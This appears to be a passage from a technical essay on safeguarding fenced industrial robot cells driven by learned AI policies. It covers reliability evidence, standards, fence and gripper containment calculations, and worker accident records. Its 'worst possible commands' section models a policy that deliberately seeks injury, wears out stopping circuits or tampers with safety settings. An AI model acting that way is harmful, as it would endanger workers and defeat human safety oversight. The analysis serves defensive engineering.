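Suppose the example robot makes 600 picks an hour, with a one in a billion chance of a dangerous error on each familiar part. Its dangerous error rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for level d. The plant then adds a new, shiny part on which the chance is one in 10,000. If only 1 per cent of the picks involve the new part, the rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times higher. The policy has not changed, and the record from millions of earlier hours is still accurate for the old mix of parts.

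Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, an undated white paper from a maker of robots and safety equipment, makes the same argument about changing inputs. Omron adds that engineers cannot check a learned system by comparing two copies, because copies that work correctly may still give different outputs for the same input. This objection is weaker, because engineers can often remove the difference by giving both copies the same random numbers. But an unfamiliar image that causes an error in one copy will then cause the same error in the other, which is a common-cause failure.

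ISO (2024), in its document on AI in road vehicles, distinguishes random hardware errors and systematic errors from what it calls output insufficiencies. A policy can misjudge an unfamiliar part even when its hardware has no faults and its code does what the programmers intended.

For machinery in general, the main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It warns that training data may miss important cases and that continued learning moves a system away from its tested behaviour. It also notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. But the report does cover conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, as in the example cell.

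TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes its six usage levels. At A1, AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At D, AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have segregated the two. Three technology classes indicate how far engineers can develop and review the AI by existing methods. At level D, existing methods are enough to reduce the risk, even if nobody can fully review the AI.

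Flehmig and colleagues put their own system at level D. Its learned models forecast how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, but they only advise the operators. An independent shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches its flammable limit. The policy in the example cell, however, controls the hazard itself, including how fast the arm is moving when the door opens. The cell therefore belongs at level D only if the designer has based the door's distance on the worst speed, load and reach, so that the policy's choices cannot make the arm stop too late.

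TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, shows that Part 1 will, like TR 5469, cover conventional safety functions for systems that use AI, but will set requirements rather than offer information. Voting on the ISO/IEC committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### Other evidence about learned components

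Learned components can be assessed even though they lack a constant failure rate. Engineers debated the same issue for ordinary software decades ago. Bertolino and Strigini distinguish a "statistical" position, which requires inference from realistic testing or operation, from a "perfectionist" one, which requires convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two kinds of evidence can support each other.

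Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how. Good development practice and review give an assessor some confidence, p, that a program is free of faults. Operation without failures then adds to that confidence. If the assessor makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty program would fail, then after any period without a failure, the probability of getting through another period of the same length is at least

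2√p / (1 + √p)

With p = 0.9 this is 97.4 per cent. After one clean year the assessor could expect another with at least that probability, which is far more than one year of testing could justify without the prior confidence. The chance of a dangerous error in the next year could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, about fifty times the figure for the example cell's door circuit.

The method also requires a justification for the assumed 90 per cent probability that the software is free of faults. For a conventional program, an assessor can look for one by comparing the code with a specification. ISO/IEC lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI, and few people would be confident that a policy with billions of trained parameters is completely free of faults. If that probability, p, is only 0.1, the guaranteed chance of a second clean year drops to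 48 per cent.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments (2018)* applies this kind of conservative reasoning to robots, because nobody can run enough tests to observe their rarest catastrophic failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems (2025)* extends the reasoning to records that contain some failures, which is probably the more realistic case for a learned policy.

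Another approach splits the dangerous event into parts that are easier to test. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees (2026)* does this for a learned system that predicts where a person's body will be. The researchers first measure how often predictions fail on test data. They then replay the failed predictions with the person at random positions around a simulated robot and count how often a failure leads to contact. If each probability is below one in a thousand, their product is below one in a million. About 3,700 clean trials for each part would support that with 95 per cent confidence overall, compared with 3 million for a direct test. The result still depends on how closely the test motions match what people in the factory do.

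Redundant hardware protects against the failure of a single computer. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which two computer boards watch for people in parallel, and presents it as a path towards Category 3 and level d. If one board crashes, the other can still trigger a stop, but if both run the same model and it fails to recognise a crouching worker, both boards will miss the worker.

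Engineers can also surround a policy with checks. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a worker entered the space of an arm trained by reinforcement learning. Each check raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together did better than any one alone, though the checks sometimes intervened unnecessarily. Fraunhofer IKS says AI functions cannot yet guarantee enough reliability by themselves, but concludes that the checks make them usable where safety is critical. Even if all 10,000 scenarios ended safely, that would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 go wrong.

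The evidence that learned components are reliable is still much weaker than the evidence for a door switch and two contactors, though Omron goes too far in treating learned components as impossible to evaluate. Where a fence is practical, the plant can use the policy to pick parts without having to establish whether it is reliable around people.

### The worst possible commands

Suppose somebody replaces the policy in the example cell with a program that always issues the command most likely to injure a person. The program receives the same camera images and can send any target the robot's interface accepts.

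Even if the policy swings the arm towards a worker at full stretch and full speed just as they touch the door, the worker is safe, because the designer assumed that motion when deciding how far the door should be from the robot. Once the drives have lost their torque, the policy's commands have no effect. The policy also cannot move the arm beyond the restricted space, provided that the stops or safety-rated limits hold, so the fence panels are still far enough away.

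The program could, however, pick up something heavier than the designer expected. The door's distance assumes a load of 10 kg, but a rating alone doesn't prevent the robot from lifting more. If the gripper picked up a 20 kg bin, and the motors could swing it at the same speed, the braking time would double from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. With the 0.1 second reaction time, the first term of the distance would rise from 800 to 1,440 mm. The designer has to find the heaviest object the gripper could lift, or fit a limit that stops the robot when the load is too great.

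The program could also wear out the stopping circuit. Reliability data for contactors often take the form of B10D, the number of operations after which 10 per cent of them have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure in years is then

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

where n is the number of operations a year. With a B10D of a million and ten stops a day on 250 days, the result is 4,000 years. If the program ran into a safety limit once a minute and each violation opened the contactors, n would be 240,000 and the result about 42 years. A plant would notice a robot that stopped every minute. A policy that touches its limits a few times an hour might go unnoticed for longer, so it makes sense to count the stops and compare them with the number in the reliability calculation.

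The program is most dangerous when someone is inside the cell with the door shut. It cannot start the robot until a worker resets the system, but it can then make the robot hit the person immediately. A well-trained policy might see the person and wait, but the five-premise argument does not assume this, so the person's safety depends on making sure the cell is empty before the reset. The program could also throw parts at the fence, or jam the bins so often that workers bypass the door switch to save time. A bad policy can therefore make premises 4 and 5 less likely to hold without affecting the stopping circuit.

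Designing for this behavior takes extra space, and perhaps no real policy behaves this way. In the earlier example, using the worst stop instead of a typical one moved the door from 240 to 800 mm from the hazard. For an arm bolted to the floor, 560 mm of floor space seems little to give up, because nobody then has to estimate how likely a bad command is.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety training can make a policy behave better but does not create a boundary between decision and movement that the policy cannot bypass. They also criticise external limits on a robot's actions, because these require somebody to define the unsafe situations in advance and depend on an accurate model of the robot's motion. An interlocked door avoids most of this difficulty because it treats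 every entry as unsafe. The designer needs only a measured stopping time and an arm that is safe without power.

### How the stop loses its independence

The worst-command program should be able to send every message that the policy's computer can send, not just motion targets. If that computer can change the safety controller's settings, premise 2 is false even when the door switch works perfectly.

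According to IFA, the most thorough separation is to write the ordinary and the safety-related software with different programming systems and run them on different controllers. Many plants prefer one system for both because it costs less. In a shared system, the ordinary software must be unable to overwrite safety variables, and safety signals must always have priority. IFA also forbids linking safety signals to ordinary ones with a logical OR. If the rule for motion were "the door is shut OR the policy is ready", the policy could run the robot with the door open. With AND, the policy could keep the robot still but could not run it with the door open. Modern programming tools check such rules automatically, which helps catch errors that would otherwise show up only in rare combinations of events.

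Settings are easier to tamper with than circuits. Suppose the designer of the example cell halved the arm's speed with a safety-rated limit, which reduced the first term of the door's distance to 480 mm. A technician later restores full speed to clear a backlog. A person walking through the door can reach the hazard zone in 0.3 seconds, but the arm now takes 0.5 seconds to stop. No part has failed, and the calculated rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is unchanged. IFA's outline of a safety specification therefore includes protected access to safety parameters, for example by a key switch or a code. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, lists security among the new or revised topics in the later edition of ISO 13849-1.

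Remote access lets a technician change safety limits from another building, without seeing who is in the cell. Reading data remotely does not impair the stop. The plant can require a physical action at the cell for changes to safety limits and for the reset after somebody has been inside, because the policy's computer cannot fake that action by sending a message.

Updates can carry a fault across the same boundary. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, divides a robot into physical, system, decision and cloud layers and argues that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. The survey covers machines from drones to cars and does not measure how often this happens in fenced cells. But a single download may contain both a new policy and new software for the robot's drives, and the drive software can lengthen the stop.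 If the two arrive separately, the plant can update the policy every week and repeat the stopping test only when the drive software or the safety settings change. Many safety controllers also display a checksum, a short number calculated from their settings, which an engineer can compare with the approved value after each update.

Sharing information in one direction, from the guard to the policy, is usually harmless. Flehmig and colleagues let their learned models and the emergency shutdown use the same gas sensors, because the shutdown does not wait for the models' output. The policy in the example cell can likewise receive the door signal and begin slowing the arm. The signal should reach it through a separate, electrically isolated output, so that a short circuit in the policy's computer cannot make an open door look shut.

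Some robots cannot fully separate the two functions. The walking humanoid described earlier needs its balancing software to stop upright. If one learned policy both picked the parts and kept the robot balanced, replacing it with the worst-command program would also remove the robot's ability to stop this way.

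## Keeping the robot and its load inside the cell

The fifth premise is that the robot and its load stay inside the fence. A program that always issued the most dangerous command might drive the arm into a panel or release a part in mid-swing. An ordinary fence is designed to keep people out, and its ability to contain a robot depends on the robot's weight and speed. For most industrial robots, something else has to stop the arm before it hits the fence.

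### How hard a robot can hit a fence

ISO 14120 (ISO, 2015), the standard for guards, covers impact resistance and the containment of ejected parts, but it does not specify how strong a robot's fence has to be. According to ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells*, the only energy limit in the standard's annex on fence tests is 115 joules, which represents a person walking into the fence, and the tests are optional. *How strong must guard fencing be?*, by the fencing manufacturer Axelent, adds that there is no minimum for impacts from inside the cell, so the designer has to calculate the impact energy as ½mv².

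In the example cell, a 10 kg load moving at 2 m/s has 20 joules of kinetic energy. If the moving arm adds the equivalent of another 30 kg at that speed, the total is still only 80 joules. Axelent's *Keeping people out or robots in?* (2020) reports that the company's fences suit impacts of up to about 1,200 to 1,600 joules, or 2,000 and more with reinforcement.

A very big, fast robot can have more than 5,000 joules of kinetic energy, according to Axelent, and the stopping data for ABB's IRB 760 support this. That arm travels 1.8 m in the 0.75 seconds it takes to stop. If it brakes evenly, it starts at 4.8 m/s, and at that speed its 450 kg load alone has about 5,200 joules. Comparing a robot's energy with the energy a fence withstood in a test may also overestimate the fence's strength, because the test delivers a single blow, while a robot's motor keeps pushing until something cuts its power.

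A fence that holds may still not protect the person beside it, because the panel can bend outwards and fingers fit through mesh. ABB gives 200 mm as the minimum distance between a mesh with 40 by 40 mm openings and the edge of the restricted space. It also quotes the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, which normally lets a fence serve as the robot's limit only if the robot cannot deform it dangerously. In practice, this restricts the option to small robots in boxes with solid polycarbonate walls, and the integrator has to calculate and test whether the walls withstand every possible impact.

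Documented cases of robots breaking through fences are hard to find. Axelent writes that robots injure people almost exclusively inside the hazard zone. It also mentions accidents in which a robot crashed into a workpiece or a machine and sent pieces flying, but gives no dates or numbers. OSHA lists failed grippers and broken grinding wheels as sources of projectiles, but the victims in all four accidents it describes were within the robot's reach. Korean accident records do include people hit by flying objects. Most of this experience probably comes from robots running taught programs, which keep the arm away from the fence during normal work, so it is weak evidence about how often a learned policy would hit the fence.

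### Stops, switches and software

Robots therefore need other devices to define the restricted space. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that a robot must be designed so that mechanical stops can be fitted to its main axis, the one with the largest range of movement. The next two axes must allow for mechanical, electromechanical or electronic limits.

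A mechanical stop works even if every computer in the cell has failed. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* notes that designers who use one need not allow for braking distance, because the arm cannot move past the stop.

However, the stop is abrupt. If it brings a load moving at 2 m/s to rest within 2 cm, the deceleration is 100 m/s², about ten times gravity and twenty times the normal braking in the example cell. The arm stays inside the restricted space, but the part may fly out of the gripper.

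Rigid objects near a robot can also trap people. CDC, the US public-health agency, described a fatal 1984 accident in which a robot crushed a worker against a pole that the plant had installed as a safeguard. DGUV calls for at least half a metre between the robot and the fence when someone inside the cell tests a program at full speed.

Electromechanical limits use switches that a joint trips as it turns. DGUV says new installations rarely use these limits, since most robots can now monitor their position with safety-rated electronics, which have no switches to wear out.

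Robots also have position limits in their ordinary software. These are useful for production, but *Restricting the working space*, a page from an older ABB manual on ManualsLib, warns that an area limited only by software cannot count as a safe zone. According to DGUV, this is because the electronics that run the production task do not normally meet the requirements for a safety function. A separate two-channel system has to supervise them.

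A limit that a policy has learned in training is weaker than one set in ordinary software, because the policy does not compare the arm's position with a fixed number. A safety filter that checks the policy's commands counts as ordinary software unless it was built and assessed as a safety function.

Collision sensors are a poor substitute for any of these limits. Most are meant to protect the robot, and ABB says they can't be relied on to stop the robot before it damages a guard. Some manufacturers do offer collision detection as a safety function. Doosan Robotics' *Safety rated monitoring function* lists one at performance level d, with 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. But it reacts only after contact, so it can't keep the arm from hitting the fence.

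### How a safety-rated limit works

Sensors in the robot's joints measure the joint angles. *Detailed Introduction to Dual Check Safety (DCS) in Robotic Work Cells* (Futrell, 2024) describes a system for FANUC robots in which two processors check the motor data against the permitted positions and speeds and compare their results. If they find a violation or an error, they shut off motor power through two separate channels. These checks do not depend on why the arm is moving, or on whether the command came from a taught program or a learned policy.

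To monitor a space, the controller has to work out where the whole arm is. Epson surrounds four joints of a six-axis arm with imaginary spheres. For a flat boundary at a distance D in front of the robot, the condition for each sphere i is

xᵢ(q) + rᵢ ≤ D

where q stands for the joint angles, xᵢ(q) is how far forward the sphere's centre is at those angles, and rᵢ is its radius. When any sphere crosses the boundary, the controller triggers safe torque off. A separate function monitors ten speeds, including the rotation of all six joints and the speed of the tool.

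Some monitors cover only part of the arm. FANUC's *R-30iA Dual Check Safety (DCS) Position and Speed Check* (2019) describes a check on the tool centre point, a single reference point on the tool. An arm can keep that point inside the permitted zone while its elbow extends outside it. The same product can also limit each joint's angle, and a designer could use those limits to keep the elbow inside the zone.

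The monitor also cannot detect what the robot is holding. A 40 cm rod extends 20 cm beyond the gripper if the robot grips it in the middle, and the full 40 cm if it grips one end. A programmer would choose one grip and keep it, but a learned policy may use either, so the outermost sphere has to enclose the longest part when it is held so that it sticks out the furthest. Epson warns that the tool dimensions in its safety software are not linked to those in its ordinary programming software. If a technician fits a longer gripper and updates only the ordinary settings, the monitor will still use the old gripper's dimensions.

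Plants sometimes need more than one set of limits. FANUC and Epson controllers both let safety inputs switch limits on and off, for instance when an operator steps on a pressure-sensitive mat. On Epson's controller, a low signal activates the limit, so a broken wire activates it too. As with other safety settings, the policy must not be able to change these inputs. On FANUC's controller, a change to the limits can turn on a warning light.

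According to both ABB and DGUV, electronic limits must meet performance level d with Category 3. Doosan Robotics lists a failure rate for its collision detection that would mean about one dangerous failure in 640 years for a robot running 4,000 hours a year. Such a failure might never matter with a taught program, because the arm never approaches the limit, but a learned policy may bring the arm near the limit every day, so the arm would soon go past it if the limit failed.

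### Limits for the whole reach

Axelent says integrators almost always place the fence inside the robot's maximum space, the full area it can reach, to save floor area. A taught program still keeps the arm clear of the fence in normal operation, even if the safety limits are badly set. A learned policy doesn't guarantee this, so the designer must either fence the robot's entire reach or reduce that reach with limiting devices.

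In the example cell, the arm, gripper and part reach 1.5 m from the base. With 200 mm between the restricted space and the mesh, a fence around the whole reach would be 3.4 m across. If the bins are all on one side, the designer can save much of that floor space by limiting the arm to that half of the circle.

A safety-rated limit must act before the arm reaches the edge. At full speed, the example arm's base joint turns at 1.54 radians per second. If the monitor and the robot take 0.1 seconds to react, the joint turns through 0.15 radians before braking starts and another 0.31 while it brakes. The total is 26.4 degrees, or 0.6 m at the tool. The limit must therefore act 26.4 degrees before each end of the half-circle, so the policy can use only 127 of the 180 degrees.

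Halving the speed reduces the overrun to 8.8 degrees at each end and leaves 162 degrees. A slower arm can use more of the cell, which may be worth the lost speed for some tasks. But Epson requires the calculation to use the robot's maximum speed unless a safety-rated limit enforces the lower speed.

The plant can add an ordinary software limit slightly inside the safety-rated one, where the arm slows down gently. This reduces wear on the brakes and contactors, and the policy can be trained to stay within the software limit. If that limit fails, the safety-rated limit still stops the arm.

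A robot on a track needs more care, because the track extends its reach and adds to its speed. Machine Design reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires manufacturers to explain how their axis and speed limits apply when the base is moving.

### Thrown and dropped loads

Limits on the arm do not hold the part. If the gripper lets go, the part continues at the speed it had. Ignoring air resistance, a part released horizontally from a height h hits the floor after

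t = √(2h / g)

where g is 9.81 m/s², and it lands a distance vt away. From 1.5 m the fall takes 0.55 seconds. A 10 kg load released at 2 m/s therefore lands 1.1 m away. It hits the floor with 167 joules, of which 20 come from the swing and 147 from the fall. A 1 kg part that a faster robot releases at 7 m/s lands 3.9 m away.

A policy may release the part at any angle. A part released at speed v from height h lands at most (v/g)√(v² + 2gh) away, and one released straight up rises v²/(2g) above the release point.

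| Release from 1.5 m | 10 kg at 2 m/s | 1 kg at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Landing distance, horizontal release | 1.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Landing distance, best angle | 1.2 m | 6.3 m |
| Greatest height above the floor | 1.7 m | 4.0 m |
| Energy on reaching the floor | 167 J | 39 J |

The 10 kg load cannot clear a fence 2 m high. The light part can, and it may be 3.9 m above the floor only 1 m from the point of release. The cell then needs a roof, a much higher fence or a slower robot. Without a roof, the designer has to limit release height and speed together. A part released at 1.5 m stays below the top of a 2 m fence if its speed is limited to 3.1 m/s, but for a part released at 1.8 m the limit drops to 2.0 m/s.

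Mesh that keeps hands out may still let parts through. A steel rod 30 mm thick and 18 cm long weighs 1 kg and fits end-on through a 40 mm opening. Axelent suggests metal or polycarbonate panels for objects that could pass through mesh, and notes that they may be needed only in certain places. Limiting the panels to those places saves money when the robot runs a taught program, because its swings always go the same way. A robot driven by a learned policy may swing towards any side of the restricted space, so the designer would need panels wherever a thrown part could arrive.

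The fence must also be strong enough to stop the heavy load. The load gains energy as it falls, so it would hit a panel hardest near the floor, with up to 167 joules. A panel that passed a 115-joule test might not stop it. The load's shape also matters, because a sharp corner concentrates the same energy on one or two wires.

Broken tools are a separate problem because their energy does not come from the arm. A 100 g piece of a grinding wheel moving at 50 m/s has 125 joules of kinetic energy even if the robot is standing still. Cells with such tools need an enclosure designed to contain fragments. Liquids also need their own assessment. ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of handling molten metal and acids from its scope (ISO, 2025).

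The door is a particular weakness because it cannot catch anything while open. Suppose a worker opens it while the arm is moving towards it at 2 m/s, and the load slips out as braking begins, 0.4 m inside the edge of the restricted space. The load lands 0.7 m outside that edge. If the door is only the calculated 0.8 m from the edge, the load lands 10 cm short of the door and may slide or bounce into the worker's legs, even though the stop has worked as designed and the arm is nowhere near the worker.

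### Grippers that keep hold

It is better not to lose the part at all. A gripper with two fingers that holds a part by friction needs a force N on each finger of at least

N = m(g + a) / 2μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction and a is the deceleration when the arm brakes while moving down. With a μ of 0.3, a 10 kg part at rest needs 164 newtons per finger. Braking at 5 m/s² raises this to 247 newtons. A gripper chosen only for the weight of the part could therefore drop it whenever somebody opens the door.

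Axelent recommends grippers that lock the part in place rather than relying on friction or clamping force alone. This is difficult when a learned policy picks mixed parts, because a lock that fits one part may not fit the next. The policy may also grip a part badly. The designer can test the worst grips under full braking, or reduce the robot's speed until a part that slips from a poor grip would stay inside the cell.

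The gripper must also hold its load when the power fails. A spring can keep its fingers closed, but a suction cup needs a reserve of vacuum. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, links the European requirements on power failure and on falling or ejected objects to its clause on end-effectors. In an article on the 2025 revision, IBF Solutions gives the example of a safe stop that does not unintentionally release the load.

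None of this helps if the policy tells the gripper to open in mid-swing. The robot has to open its gripper to do its job, but the safety controller can block the command unless the arm is moving slowly. At 250 mm/s, a part released from 1.5 m lands only 14 cm away. Epson's controller has safety outputs that indicate whether a speed limit is active, and a designer could wire the gripper to open only when a limit is active. This would rule out policies that toss parts into bins to save time, but most robots slow down to place a part anyway.

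A 2 m fence is therefore enough for the example cell, provided that safety-rated limits keep the arm off the panels and its speed low enough that a lost part cannot fly over the top. For older robots, which may have no such limits, Axelent suggests a stronger fence or light curtains inside the cell that detect the robot coming too close. A plant that puts a learned policy on an old robot should first check whether the robot has these limits, because the taught program may have been the only thing keeping the arm away from the fence.

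## People inside the cell

Once the fence contains the arm and its load, the people most at risk are those who go inside. Opening the door of the example cell stops the robot, but when the door is closed, the interlock cannot detect whether a worker is still kneeling behind the bins. The interlock alone therefore cannot establish the third premise, that nobody is inside the fence when the robot starts to move. That premise depends on what people do between closing the door and pressing the start button.

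### How people came to be inside

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. He had climbed to the third level of a storage rack where one-ton transfer vehicles fetched parts. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), someone had asked him to collect parts by hand, and the arm of one vehicle struck him from behind. Sullivan, a judge on the Michigan appeal court that later heard part of the case, wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

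Accounts of the plant's safeguards also differ. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million after the family claimed the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Hackaday writes that the plant had a tag-out system, in which workers hang a tag on a switched-off machine to tell others not to start it, but that nobody had taught Williams to use it.

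Investigators recorded much more about the July 1984 accident in which a robot crushed a worker against a safety pole. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, describe a robot that took castings out of a die-casting machine, cooled them and put them into a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate separated it from the workers, but there was an 81 cm gap between the gate and the die-casting machine and a 48 cm gap at the far end of the rails.

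A 34-year-old operator entered the cell while the robot was running, either by one of the gaps or by getting over or through the rails. He had an air hose, probably to clean scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next workstation, who could not see the robot from there, heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The operator died five days later.

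Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated the accident for NIOSH, suggest that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor, because a training course three weeks earlier had warned him not to enter. But they also found that neither he nor the managers had recognised the danger at the back of the robot. NIOSH noted that the gate was interlocked but no other device could detect a person. The company then replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps. The accident was therefore at least as much a failure of the first premise, that people outside cannot reach the hazard, as of the third.

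It is also unclear how a worker who died in March 2004 got into a robot cell. According to an OSHA summary reprinted in SafetyNow's *Warehouse Automation Robots AGVs and Worker Interaction Safety Fatality File*, the cell had solid walls on three sides, a chain-link fence on the fourth and interlocked gates. Investigators found the gates closed after the accident. The worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through a conveyor opening.

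In other accidents, people entered through the door and the robot restarted while they were inside. In June 2016, 20-year-old Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a cell at Ajin USA, a car-parts supplier in Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. The robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her, according to an OSHA statement quoted in Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA found that Ajin had no procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance. The company pleaded guilty in 2020, and a court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023).

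SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar accident from December 2024. An 18-year-old maintenance worker went into the cage to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

Two more cases come from The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that links both to numbered OSHA accident summaries. In the first, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell in March 2018 to adjust a sensor. He then told the operator to restart the robots so he could check the repair, apparently while he was still in the cell. He watched the three robots complete two cycles, and during the third he stepped into the area of one robot, which came down on his head. The operator knew about him, so a rule requiring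 the operator to check for people before a restart would have saved him only if it also forbade restarting with anyone inside.

The second, The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, concerns a worker who entered a machine while troubleshooting a laser in February 2019 and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker, rupturing an intestine. The summary does not explain why the worker closed the door or what started the arm, but with the door closed, the interlock no longer kept the robot from moving.

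Restarting a robot while someone is inside the cell is an old problem. Sanderson and colleagues list four earlier deaths in Japan. In one, a worker restarted a robot before he was completely out of its way, and in another, somebody started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

### Four sets of accident records

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or crushed the victim. Layne identified the deaths by searching the short descriptions in the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then checking each match by hand.

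The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths. In at least 12 of these, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, much like Elsea and the worker in 2018. Layne treats such counts as lower bounds because many descriptions leave out details. Maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the cases up to 2004 and 73 per cent of the later ones, but the later descriptions are longer. Only ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, so the study cannot show how many victims worked in a cell with an interlocked door, or how they got past the door.

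Keyword searches return irrelevant cases and miss relevant ones. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include a death from natural causes and a finger amputation during the removal of a tyre. Layne's manual check removes these false matches, but it cannot recover a robot death described with a different word.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined nonfatal injuries using the reports that US employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries, such as amputations. It identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke legs and feet. Because of the amputations, the researchers called for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A door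 switch cannot detect a hand, so it protects fingers only if the rest of the fence keeps them out and the robot stays stopped while somebody works on the gripper. Like Layne, the researchers found that the reports lacked detail and asked for more structured ones.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the four studies. It covers 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved at most a week off work. It is also the only one that tried to record whether each robot was in a cage. The reviewers found that the robot was caged in 150 cases and uncaged in 336, but they could not tell in the other 590.

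It is tempting to conclude that uncaged robots are more than twice as dangerous. That would hold only if people spent equal time around both kinds, and Suresh and colleagues had no reliable employee counts from which to calculate injury rates. The answer changes with the missing figure:

| Hours near caged robots per hour near uncaged robots | Injury rate near uncaged robots, relative to caged |
|---|---|
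| 9 | 20 times as high |
| 1 | 2.2 times as high |
| 1/3 | 0.75 times as high |

The undetermined cases add to the uncertainty. Even assuming equal hours, the ratio would be 0.45 if all 590 robots had been caged and 6.2 if none had been.

Many of these injuries were also unrelated to a robot's movement. Falls, slips and trips account for 114 claims. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounts for 222. In 202 claims the robot had no power. An interlock could not have prevented most of these.

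Suresh and colleagues classified 815 of the claims (75.7 per cent) as "collaborative", but that share mainly reflects how broad the category was. They coded the application, and their examples include assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, which conventional robots also do. A "collaborative" claim therefore did not necessarily involve a cobot, which manufacturers design to work beside people without a fence. Their data also begin in 2001, more than a decade before the earliest standards they mention for collaborative robot arms.

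Claims fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed. This is plausible, since claims fell while robots became more common, but the number of people working near robots in the insured companies is unknown. The data also exclude most very large employers in Ohio, which insure themselves, and this is a serious gap because carmakers are among the heaviest users of robots.

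South Korean records give more detail on what people were doing. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators. Forty-six per cent happened while the robot was in operation, 43 per cent during maintenance and 11 per cent during installation or preparation. The accidents in operation mostly involved irregular tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The robot caught or crushed somebody in 191 cases and collided with somebody in 134. Flying parts or tools that had come loose hit 12 people. These 12 cases are the clearest evidence in the four studies for the containment problem, though Lee and colleagues do not say whether any of the victims stood outside a fence.

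Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions, but this division is hard to defend. The largest group under behaviour, with 148 cases, is access to dangerous places or parts. If a worker can walk up to a moving robot, one could equally attribute the accident to a missing guard. Lee and colleagues also classify as behaviour 13 cases in which somebody else operated the robot, although they list missing safety devices among the possible reasons.

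Lee and colleagues' own case studies support this. In two of the three robot tasks whose risk assessments they examined, operators loaded and unloaded parts less than 2 m from a robot with no physical barrier. If one of these operators had reached into the robot's path, the classification could have recorded an unsafe act and omitted the missing fence. Fatigue and tight deadlines, which Lee and colleagues want risk assessments to include, may well have contributed to many accidents. But an engineer who expects people to be tired and hurried has more reason to choose a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention.

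### Injuries that never happened

The four studies can't show how many injuries guards have prevented, because they all start from people who were injured. Nobody files a claim when a worker opens a door, the robot stops, and the worker clears the jam.

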